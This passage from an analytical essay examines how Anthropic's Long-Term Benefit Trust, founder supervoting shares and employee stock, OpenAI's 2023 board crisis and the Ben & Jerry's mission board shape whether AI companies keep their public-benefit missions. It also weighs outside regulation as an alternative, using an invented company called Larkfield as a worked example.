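The 2023 design contained a failsafe that let a large enough majority of shareholders change or end the trustees' powers. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make a major change to the Trust: the trustees could agree on it with the shareholders, they could agree on it with the directors (only until the Trust gained its board majority), or a supermajority of shareholders could impose it without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow over time, because the company expected to have less need to experiment and more at stake as its technology advanced.

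Anthropic did not say how large the supermajority was. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that outsiders could not tell whether the Trust had any real power while its terms stayed secret. The critique also raised the clause that let shareholders enforce the trust agreement. If a few large investors held enough votes to abolish the Trust, the trustees would have to consider what those investors would tolerate before opposing them.

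The same critic later obtained the company's charter and became more optimistic. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found that the charter would give the Trust substantial protection from amendments once it elected three of the five directors. But the trust agreement, a separate document, was still secret. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists 75 per cent of certain votes as one of two routes that existed before November 2025. The other required majorities among the founders and the preferred shareholders, who are mostly investors from earlier funding rounds.

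As late as October 2026, loops found nothing in the charter that let shareholders override the Trust and inferred that any such power must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Even converting the Class T shares into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic filed its trust and founder agreements with the US Securities and Exchange Commission later that month. So for about three years, the company had asked the public to rely on trustees without disclosing the terms on which others could remove them. The critics were right to complain about that, even if the charter turned out stronger than they had feared.

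### The share listing of November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the company expects to net about $117 billion from the public offering and a concurrent private sale. The listing introduced new voting rights. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve extra votes for its leaders. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* noted that they had never had such votes before.

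Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that companies file before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9 per cent of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
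| T | The Trust, which has one share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders, which has one share | 50.1 per cent of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The seven founders are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a fund for public benefit. By these figures, the founders together own about a tenth of the company, but the Class F share gives them a majority of the general vote, which issuing more Class A shares cannot dilute.

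The founders hold somewhat more than 50.1 per cent of the vote, because they can also vote their Class A shares. Rijo adds that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities under agreements the charities can't revoke.

The Trust and the founders hold different kinds of power. To see how they interact, suppose that Larkfield has copied Anthropic's structure in full.

### When the trustees oppose the founders

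Larkfield's founders want to release the model that helps amateurs break into hospital networks, but the trustees want the company to wait four months for the repair.

1. The trustees raise the matter with the directors they elected, since they cannot forbid the release themselves.
2. If all four of those directors agree, they outvote the other three and order the delay. They can also dismiss a chief executive who refuses to carry it out.
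3. If one of the four sides with the founders, the release wins by four votes to three. The trustees can then remove that director and elect another, if there is time.
4. The founders cannot use their 50.1 per cent to remove any of the four, because the general vote does not cover those seats.

On paper, the trustees win as long as they fill their four board seats and act quickly. But according to Zinner, the Trust needs an additional approval to fill one of those seats. If that seat stayed empty, the board could split three to three. The chief executive broke ties under the early October charter, and if that rule still applied, the founders would get their release.

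The founders also know much more about the model than the trustees do. Larkfield's managers write the safety reports, decide what counts as a serious warning and have a launch date in mind. Trustees who meet occasionally may never realise there was something to dispute.

### When outside shareholders oppose the trustees

Next, suppose that Larkfield's board turns down the foreign ministry's surveillance contract, and the outside shareholders want the $90 million and a new board. Even if they all vote together, they have at most 49.9 per cent of the general vote, so they cannot elect a single director while the founders are united against them. In its filing, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that their votes will generally not affect any outcome.

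Some of the largest investors have even less say. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 per cent, not counting some extra shares, and all of that stock is Class N. If either sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares normally convert to Class A and gain votes, but those votes are part of the same 49.9 per cent.

A takeover is difficult for the same reason. The buyer who offered $9 billion for Larkfield could have won over ordinary shareholders with the premium alone. Under Anthropic's structure, the buyer would normally need approval from both the board, where the Trust elects a majority, and the shareholders, where the founders hold most of the votes. The Trust's directors and the founders can also each block an attempt to drop PBC status.

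Investors can still apply pressure in other ways. Amazon and Google sell Anthropic computing capacity, and Google has also agreed to lend or invest more if Anthropic meets certain conditions. Zinner points out that such contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not, but that there is no evidence a supplier has used those rights to influence Anthropic. Even so, Anthropic has roughly $900 billion of spending commitments and will think carefully before offending the firms it depends on.

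### When employees side with the founders

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that if the trustees' directors block the founders' release, the founders can also overrule the Trust with the employees' support. The employees have this role through Class E.

Before the listing, the threat to the Trust came mainly from investors. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of them could terminate it, and called this a kill switch. The founders owned only a modest part of the company and would have needed the support of many other shareholders to do so. Since the listing, outside investors cannot reach a majority of the general vote, let alone a supermajority, without the founders. The listing therefore made the Trust safer from investors who want more profit, but it left the trustees exposed to the founders, the people they are most likely to disagree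 with about a particular model.

How serious this is depends on the employees. Engineers understand the technology better than most investors do, and many joined because of the mission. Class E gives them a say that a PBC's staff normally lack. If the founders tried to remove the trustees to release something reckless, the staff could refuse to help.

But employees depend on the founders for their jobs and promotions, and many own shares that would rise in value after a profitable launch. In 2023 OpenAI's staff took their chief executive's side against the board that had dismissed him. Rijo reports that Anthropic's employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a competitor. The rule prevents rivals from acquiring votes by hiring people, but it also takes the vote away from anyone who leaves for another laboratory in protest.

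If Larkfield's founders and staff overruled the Trust, the company would still be a PBC. According to KSL, Anthropic's directors would have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions even if Class T passed to someone not bound by the mission. The only remaining constraint would then be the balancing duty, which is weak.

### Seven founders as guardians of the mission

In the filing, Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The main argument for giving them control is that a listed company's shareholders react to every quarter's results, and a board that delays a model may have to explain a fall in the share price the same afternoon. The trustees' four directors could withstand that pressure without Class F, but impatient investors could then elect the other three directors and pass shareholder resolutions against the company's policy. They would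 also control the shareholder vote on any attempt to drop PBC status.

Other details support the founders' case. They divided the company almost equally among themselves, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, so no single person has the position that Elon Musk had at xAI. At least four of the seven have to agree on how to cast the Class F vote. If they can't, it splits in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if the founders deadlock on a resolution that 70 per cent of Class A votes favour, 70 per cent of the Class F votes also go in favour, and the resolution passes with 70 per cent, as it would without the Class F share.

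The arrangement is also less unusual than it looks. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Page and Brin gave much the same reason for having extra votes at Google.

Google's history is also a reason to doubt founder control, since its founders' votes did not stop the company from dropping its ban on weapons work. Founder control protects the mission from investors, but not from founders who change their minds or become so sure of their good intentions that they stop listening to warnings. Anthropic's seven founders, who include a brother and sister and have worked together for years, may all overlook the same problem.

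The founders' finances are another difficulty. The Trust's designers wanted people without a financial stake to hold the decisive votes, yet a cautious decision that cut Anthropic's value by 10 per cent would reduce each founder's holding by about $2 billion. The founders have pledged to give away most of their shares, which should weaken the temptation to avoid such decisions, though the prospect of more money for a favourite cause can also tempt people.

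Frazier makes a related criticism, calling the choice of five trustees for such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The same could be said of any board or court. The structure should be judged by whether someone else can correct a bad choice. At Anthropic, the trustees can correct the founders only through the board, and the founders need the employees' support to correct the trustees. This is better than control by seven founders alone, though it would be better still if the trustees' powers did not depend on the goodwill of the founders' employees.

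### After the founders leave

The Class F share ends once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so the share can outlast the departure of four of them. If only three were left, two of them could control Anthropic's general shareholder vote by agreeing with each other. They could do so even after giving away almost all of their shares, because Class F does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own.

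When Class F ends, Class A shareholders will have the whole general vote and will elect three directors. The Trust will still elect four, because its share does not expire. The board will also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years, which slows any attempt to replace the directors.

Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on, though he regards it as a body for good governance, not AI safety. At present its trustees can rely on founders who have spent their careers building AI systems and worrying about them. Future trustees may have to decide whether to delay a model when the chief executive advising them wants to release it, and at least one of them will need to be able to tell whether that advice is wrong.

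## The case that only outside law can hold an AI company to its mission

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trustees can dismiss directors, but they can't supply a company with money, chips or engineers. Sceptics think this matters more than who holds the votes. An AI company needs enormous amounts of all three, so anyone who can withhold one of them can make a board reconsider, even without a vote. Sceptics therefore expect mission drift, in which profit gradually takes priority over a company's public purpose, regardless of its charter. Many conclude that only governments can prevent it.

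### Why well-meaning owners may not be enough

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this process "amoral drift". As the Harvard Law Review note *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) explains, they reject Friedman's view that companies should pursue only profit, and they believe many shareholders would accept less money to avoid doing harm. But shareholders care mainly about harm they feel responsible for, and someone with a few shares in a large company hardly feels responsible for what it does.

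Suppose Larkfield, the invented AI company, has ordinary listed shares, and a buyer who plans to use it to sell surveillance software offers to take it over. One shareholder would gain $1,000 by accepting, but would rather lose $50,000 than personally cause the harm. The shareholder would refuse if their shares decided the outcome. But if the chance of that is only one in 10,000, the harm counts for $50,000 ÷ 10,000 = $5, and the shareholder sells. When thousands of people reason this way, the takeover succeeds, even though each would have refused if the decision had been theirs alone. Directors who expect this may take on the surveillance work themselves to keep their jobs.

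Founders can block such a takeover by moving votes away from shareholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did. The Harvard note argues that the two companies were guarding against the wrong people, and that the greater threat comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who have a large claim on future profits and provide something the company can't easily replace. Unlike shareholders, who can only sell if they are unhappy, superstakeholders can bring the company to a halt.

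### Investors who pay in stages

*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) examines company structures meant to put the public interest ahead of profit. Venture capital funds often pay a young company in instalments, and according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), Weiss worries that funds can use these staged payments to make safety a lower priority for the company.

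Suppose Larkfield needs $3 billion this year and $5 billion next year. The funds have no votes, but if the directors delay a model by four months, the funds can hint that they might not provide the $5 billion. The directors can still wait if they can raise the money elsewhere.

Roberto Tallarita, Bebchuk's co-author, wrote about AI companies in the Harvard Business Review in 2023. According to Matteo Gatti's Jotwell review of the article, Tallarita thinks a company with a watertight ban on pursuing profit would attract much less capital than rivals with looser rules.

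Investors are not always in such a strong position, though. Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026) describes AI founders so sought after that they can cut back investors' usual protections, for instance by limiting the veto over a sale to deals that return less than a set multiple of the money invested. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised when it filed to go public. A company with that much cash can survive a bad funding round, but Anthropic's spending commitments are several times larger than its cash, so it can't ignore investors for long.

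### Partners who own the computers

A large technology company is often an AI company's investor, supplier and competitor at once. Much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reportedly came as computing credits, and the Harvard note cites an interview in which Altman said losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work. Weiss argues that such partners may use their leverage to put their own interests ahead of safety.

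Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that Amazon and Google could not force a change to the Trust because they held no voting shares. But both companies supply Anthropic with computing power, and a supplier can influence a company without votes.

### Founders nobody can replace

Weiss points out that a founder whom investors, customers and engineers all trust can use that position to stop a company from focusing on safety. The directors may have the right to dismiss the founder but be afraid to do it. Tallarita adds that a company's rules bind the company but not its people. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, Microsoft was ready to hire him and his key staff. In Tallarita's view, that would have been much like buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders, and none of OpenAI's restrictions would have bound Microsoft.

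Anthropic's founders also have formal powers. According to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the Trust can fill one of its four seats only with approval from the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The trustees need the same approval to remove that director, so in a close dispute they might be unable to replace the one director whose vote they need.

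Like Mowshowitz, Tallarita worries that the founders and employees could join together against the Trust. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), dissolving the Trust would take the approval of all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders.

### Employees paid in shares

Employees are usually among those who suffer when a company pursues only profit, since it can raise profit by cutting wages. Engineers at AI companies are in a different position because they can easily find other jobs and own shares that may make them rich. In February 2024, OpenAI's staff could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

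An engineer who owns 0.02 per cent of Larkfield has shares worth $1.6 million when the company is worth $8 billion. If accepting surveillance contracts raised the company's value to $10 billion, the engineer would gain $400,000. That gain might stop a decent person from asking questions about the contracts, even if it didn't persuade them to support the work.

The amounts are much larger at Anthropic, whose 5,300 employees hold a combined $232 billion in shares, according to an estimate reported by NPR. That averages about $44 million each, or at most $17 million for the other employees if the estimate includes the seven founders. Employees other than the founders could sell at most a tenth of their shares on the first day, so most of this wealth still depended on the share price.

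The sceptics' main example is OpenAI in November 2023. After the charity's board dismissed Altman, large numbers of employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft promised jobs to all of them. Outside investors were pulling out of a planned purchase of employees' shares. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The Harvard note concludes that the board had to give in or risk destroying the company.

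This reading is plausible, but the note says it "can only speculate" about what happened. Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, but they may also have admired him or been angry that the board explained so little, and the events of one week are not enough to tell these motives apart.

Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir argue more generally in *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap* that directors chosen to serve the public at companies like OpenAI usually lack shareholders' backing or financial leverage, "rendering their influence largely symbolic", a line Fried and Reiter quote. "Symbolic" seems too strong for a board that could dismiss its chief executive, but it fits the power the board had left a few days later.

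### Could companies pay people differently?

The Harvard note considers ways to change these incentives, such as giving staff more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it causes accidents. But someone has to measure safety, and a board that is drifting from the mission might set easy goals. The note suggests leaving the measurement to an outside body like Anthropic's Trust. A bigger difficulty is that such awards usually depend on about three years of results, while some dangers may take decades to appear.

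A company could also borrow money and pay people in cash instead of shares. Under one proposal, it would issue bonds that it doesn't have to repay if it meets its social goals. Suppose Larkfield raised $500 million this way and promised never to build surveillance tools for governments. Accepting the ministry's $90 million contract would then cost it $500 million, so even directors who cared only about profit would refuse. But the bondholders would get their money back only if Larkfield broke its promise, so they would effectively be donors. OpenAI has already found that donors can't fund a leading AI company.

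### Three companies with different structures

If the sceptics are right, companies with very different structures should behave alike. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a study for the AI Now Institute, compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. Because OpenAI has changed its structure twice, Lévesque can also compare it with its own past.

Lévesque compares these structures with what the companies have done and concludes that they "all ultimately move to the beat of the market", settling any conflict in favour of financial interest. She attributes this mainly to the cost of building and running AI systems, which forces the companies to keep raising money. She cites Anthropic's operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That loss is under 4 per cent of revenue, so it is weak evidence that the company badly needs cash. Its future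 computing bills are a better reason to expect financial pressure.

The comparison is useful because it looks at conduct as well as charters, but it can't show how these three companies in the same market would have acted under other structures. Anthropic might have been less careful as an ordinary company, for example, and Alphabet more careful with trustees. Lévesque's claim that companies settle *any* conflict in favour of money is very broad. One clear case of a company giving up a substantial profit for its mission would refute it, though it wouldn't show that such sacrifices are common.

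### Two directors who tried

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley voted to dismiss Altman and then left OpenAI's board. In a 2024 Economist article, they praised some companies' genuine efforts but argued that without outside oversight, self-regulation "will end up unenforceable, especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives", as TIME quotes them.

Toner and McCauley's experience deserves some weight because they had the power that many reformers want to give directors, and when they used it, the decision lasted less than a week. But they were also parties to the dispute, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's return, rejected their account of events. A board that had prepared its staff and explained its decision better might have won.

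Their argument about enforcement doesn't depend on who was right about Altman. Public benefit status gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate", in the words of Israel, the Anthropic lawyer. A board that gives in to pressure therefore has little to fear from the people it was meant to protect.

### Is drift certain or only likely?

The Harvard note says only that drift "may" be inevitable, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. People with leverage don't always use it to demand profit. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's safety work, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and then joined Anthropic. If enough engineers with scarce skills do the same, companies that neglect safety will lose staff they can't easily replace.

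The pressures can also weaken each other, since founders who can dictate terms to investors are freer to put the mission first if they want to. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei said the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and "will not bend to either business nor political pressure". His promise proves little, but he and his co-founders have more power to keep it than the chief executive of an ordinary listed company would.

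The theory is also hard to disprove because it sets no deadline. If a company has kept to its mission for five years, a believer in drift can still say that it hasn't drifted yet. A more useful version would predict what the company will have done by a given date.

But regulators may need to act even if each company would probably hold back an unsafe model. Suppose ten companies each have a model like Larkfield's, and each has a 90 per cent chance of holding it back until it is safe. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten wait is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 per cent, so hospitals would face at least one dangerous release about two times in three. Real companies influence one another, and news of one release makes it harder for the others to wait.

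Fried and Reiter mainly worry that mission guardians may do too much, but they agree with the sceptics on this point. They expect few companies to choose guardians whom investors can't remove. They also think that guardians at one or two companies won't help society much, because rivals without them will rush to take any business those companies turn down. A law that applied to every company would avoid this problem, at least within one country.

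### Would regulators resist the same pressure?

Money that can influence a company's board can also influence a government. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. It recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards, according to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), and no public authority receives reports or can punish anyone. Three weeks later, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that the leading companies were creating a national structure to govern themselves. So in at least one important case, companies that had been asked to accept outside control got official approval for more self-regulation.

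Strine (2025), writing about AI and company law, stresses that outside regulation remains important and warns against letting corporations undermine it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Corporate Governance Paradigm for the AI Revolution* (2025) raises the concern that companies will use AI itself to sway public debate and elections, and suggests restricting their constitutional rights, especially over political speech. This drastic remedy would need the support of the politicians whom the companies are supposedly influencing.

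Countries also compete with each other. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that Chinese models that answer almost anything might lead American companies to rethink their safeguards. Legislators may feel the same pressure to relax the rules. For this reason, Gatti thinks countries should ideally regulate AI together.

Still, regulators have some advantages over directors. They normally own no shares in the companies they oversee and don't depend on them for next year's funding. A rule that every rival must follow also puts each company at less of a disadvantage than being cautious alone would. A good law is worth having for these reasons, though they don't make it likely to pass.

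### What new enforcement might look like

The proposals differ in how much they would let outsiders do. According to OODA Loop, Toner wants independent auditors, so that companies "aren't just grading their own homework", and a system for reporting incidents. BasisPoint Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* would require AI companies that are public benefit corporations to publish detailed annual reports on subjects such as safety and bias, and to have outside experts audit them. It also proposes that each company have an ethics officer who can halt a product.

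Lévesque suggests using the stricter accountability rules that apply to listed companies. She expects a stock market listing to weaken the incentive to put the mission first, but also to give activists new opportunities as shareholders. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that a listing should bring out much more information, partly because investors ask many questions. But these rules mainly protect investors, and a company that tells them it may put profit before its mission has not misled them when it does so.

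Gatti raises the possibility of letting groups other than shareholders sue, or of giving them directors who can veto sensitive decisions. Tallarita goes furthest and wants governments to adopt extraordinary controls like those for nuclear or biological dangers. These could include requiring a licence to release a powerful model. He wants such controls because, he notes, whoever controls a company normally decides what to do when something unexpected happens, but this power is no use if nobody can switch the AI off.

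Larkfield's two difficult decisions show how differently these measures would work.

| Measure | Releasing a model that helps attack hospitals | Selling surveillance software to the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits and public reports | Would probably expose the danger, but not forbid the release | Would expose the contract only if reports covered customers |
| Incident reporting | Would help after the first attack | Would help only if arrests counted as incidents |
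| Rules for listed companies | Would punish Larkfield for misleading investors | The same |
| A right for affected people to sue | Might stop it, if they found out in time | Might stop it, if judges thought it broke the mission |
| A licence for powerful models | Would stop it, if the regulator found the fault | Would not stop it unless the licence also covered uses |

Only the right to sue would enforce the mission itself. The licence would protect hospitals whether or not Larkfield had a mission, and legislators could write it without deciding what it means to benefit humanity. This is an advantage when the danger is easy to describe and everyone wants to prevent it, but it helps less when the public disagrees about what a company should do or when nobody has thought of the danger yet.

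### What the inside can do until the law arrives

Defenders of internal structures reply that a company must make decisions before legislators understand the problem. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* calls state regulation "sluggish" and puts more hope in company boards with a better claim to represent humanity. Gadinis (2026), in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, argues that company law already regulates AI, and observes that when Musk and Altman fell out over OpenAI's future, they fought in court over charitable purpose and fiduciary duty instead of going to Congress.

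A company's design may also affect its conduct in ways that a general theory of drift misses. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* describes Anthropic as existing mainly to pursue a social mission, and OpenAI as earning money that a charity can spend on good causes. The contrast is a little unfair to OpenAI, whose Foundation still appoints the board, but it is similar to Miles Brundage's worry about the 2024 plan.

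Some sceptics still see some value in corporate governance. Weiss thinks current structures may work better as advertising than as enforcement, but does not consider the whole idea doomed. Tallarita says good corporate governance can help during the transition to government control, according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). He advises companies to choose directors who see the risks differently from the people building the technology, and to look for ways to make safety profitable, which would make it depend less on the company's conscience.

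Law and internal structures can also make each other work better. An auditor's report would give Anthropic's trustees information that the managers hadn't written. If the law made every company repair the fault that threatens hospitals, Larkfield could take its four months without losing customers to a rival. Internal structures can also help a regulator, which depends on what a company's staff are willing to tell it, because directors who may lawfully put safety before profit have less reason to hide a danger. But no likely safety law would stop Larkfield from selling lawful surveillance software to the ministry for $90 million, so the directors would still have to decide for themselves whether to sell it.

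## Do people who can overrule investors protect the mission?

If the law leaves Larkfield's directors to decide about the surveillance contract, it matters who can overrule them. OpenAI and Anthropic gave much of that power to mission guardians, people whom investors did not choose and who may overrule investors for the sake of the mission. Sceptics fear that guardians will give in to financial pressure. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen but worry more about guardians who resist it and make things worse.

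### Why guardians might do too much

Shareholders can replace an ordinary director, and the director can judge roughly how well the company is doing from its share price. Guardians have no equivalent of either. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals", meaning that they act for someone, in this case humanity, who can't instruct or dismiss them. A company can't reward its guardians for success either, because nobody can measure a benefit to humanity the way an accountant measures profit.

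Sceptics conclude that guardians will do too little, since they gain nothing by resisting investors. Fried and Reiter point out that the same facts leave guardians free to do too much. A guardian may pursue a personal cause, overestimate the board's power, or care more about taking a stand than about the consequences. Investors may then lose money and the mission may suffer too, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

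This reasoning shows that guardians could do harm, but not that they usually will. Judges with life tenure have no boss and no measurable target, and most of them do the job tolerably well. But judges must give public reasons, follow earlier decisions and accept that a higher court may reverse them, which mission guardians usually don't have to do. Only experience can show how often guardians go wrong, and there is little of it. Fried and Reiter found three companies that have combined investors with guardians whose mission may clash sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

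### The bargain at Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. According to Van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, the company's share price halved between 1993 and 1999, which attracted buyers. Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought it in 2000 for $43.60 a share, beating an offer of $38 from a group that included Cohen.

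Unilever won over the Ben & Jerry's directors by agreeing to share power. It would own all the shares, appoint the chief executive and control finances and operations. A separate board of eleven would look after the social mission and the brand. Unilever chose two members, and the other nine chose their own successors. The board could block any use of the trademark that it reasonably thought inconsistent with the "Essential Integrity of the Brand".

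Under the agreement, the company would try to improve its social performance faster than it increased its sales. But as van den Hoek notes, the agreement included no guidance on how the two sides should settle a conflict. Refusing to sell ice cream somewhere could be a matter of social mission, which was the board's responsibility, or of operations, which were Unilever's.

The arrangement worked fairly well for about twenty years. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would devastate the local economy, and by its account Unilever dropped the plan. In 2017 the company stopped selling two scoops of the same flavour in Australia because the country did not allow same-sex marriage. The board and Unilever often disagreed, and the directors sometimes considered suing, but they kept their disputes private.

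### The decision on Israel

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s. He also sold it in Israeli settlements in the West Bank. In July 2020 Ben & Jerry's board, then led by Anuradha Mittal, told managers to plan an end to sales in the settlements. Zinger could not easily comply, because Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers in some places while serving them in others.

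On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, overrode the board's wishes by adding that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC News that this wasn't its position.

Fried and Reiter argue that the board went beyond its job. The agreement's listed priorities included sustainable farming and charity, and the company's articles described its mission as "nonpartisan". But the articles also mentioned eliminating injustice in "international communities", and the version that van den Hoek quotes included a promise to support nonviolent ways to achieve peace. Someone who thought selling in the settlements was unjust could cite this language to support the decision. The mission was too vague to settle who was right, and OpenAI's and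 Anthropic's missions are at least as vague.

### What did the decision cost Unilever?

The announcement led to counterboycotts, lawsuits and criticism from American politicians. At least half a dozen states told their pension funds to sell Unilever's shares or bonds, worth almost $1 billion according to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a very short time. Gioino puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months.

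These figures probably overstate the damage the board did. Three days after the announcement, Unilever's shares fell by as much as 6 per cent when the company said rising commodity prices would squeeze its profit margins. The longer period also includes January 2022, when investors reacted badly to Unilever's attempt to buy the drug company GSK's consumer health business. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement that September, but Reuters linked it to the GSK bid and the arrival of an activist investor. The states sold less than 1 per cent of the company, which was worth about $150 billion, and other investors bought those shares.

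The dispute still clearly cost Unilever a lot of money and took up a lot of its attention. A better estimate would compare its share price with those of similar companies between the announcement and the profit warning. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

### How the owners took back control

Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the settlements for as long as he liked, under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Before the board acted, he had needed to renew a licence. Fried and Reiter therefore say the guardians achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

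The board did win concessions from Unilever. It sued in July 2022, and in the settlement that December Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups. Unilever also promised to buy from Palestinian almond farmers, and the two sides later set the amount at $2 million a year for at least ten years. If Unilever's side paid all of this, Palestinian causes would receive at least $25 million that they probably would not have received otherwise. Fried and Reiter count these payments as a cost the directors imposed on Unilever, but for the directors they were a partial success.

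In 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of censoring its statements and blocking donations, which Unilever denied. In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum then limited the independent directors to nine years' service, counting years already served, which removed Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees.

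In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth, according to *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (Claims Journal, 2026). He let the former directors challenge the new rules on who may serve. Days later the company named three new independent directors and said it planned to replace the charitable foundation it had long funded. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) quotes Cohen's fear that the brand may no longer "take stands that not everybody agrees with". A spokesperson said the company remained committed to its progressive values. *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns* (Brady, 2026) reports that Cohen was still campaigning against Magnum in December.

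### Too much power or too little?

Fried and Reiter use Ben & Jerry's as their main example of guardians whom investors could not remove. Van den Hoek draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. She thinks the directors' right to choose their successors protected the mission surprisingly well, but that their veto failed because they had no means to enforce it. Unilever owned the company and employed its staff, so it could make a deal with Zinger despite the directors' veto.

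Magnum's actions since then support van den Hoek's point about enforcement but weaken her praise for the directors' right to choose their successors. If an owner can remove directors by rewriting the rules on who may serve, they were never very secure. Fried and Reiter reply that the courts had not settled whether Magnum's move was legal, and that for more than four years everyone had acted as though nobody could remove the directors. This fairly describes how much trouble the directors could cause, but they also had to be able to carry out their decisions, and they couldn't carry out the one on Israel.

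They had enough power to start a fight with Unilever but not enough to win it. With more power, they might have been able to end the sales, at a higher cost to Unilever. They might have bargained privately, as they had over the Waterbury factory, if they had had less. Van den Hoek discusses a proposal by the law scholar Patrick Corrigan to give such guardians a veto over a short list of major decisions instead of everything that touches the mission. That would reduce quarrels, but she doubts that clearer wording would have stopped Unilever.

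### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's charity had complete legal control of its for-profit company in 2023, so its directors did not have this problem, at least on paper. On 17 November the board had six members:

- Sam Altman, the chief executive
- Greg Brockman, the chair and a co-founder
- Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist
- Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive
- Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher
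- Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation

Four of OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in a video call at noon. The board announced only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it and that it had lost confidence in him. Brockman resigned in protest. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

Reporters later uncovered some of the reasons for Altman's firing. The board had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Some directors thought Altman was selling products too quickly and saying too little about the risks. He had also clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

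Microsoft, the largest investor, had only a few minutes' warning. It publicly supported the new leadership that day but privately pressed for Altman's return. Other investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, also pressed for his return. When OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die, one replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

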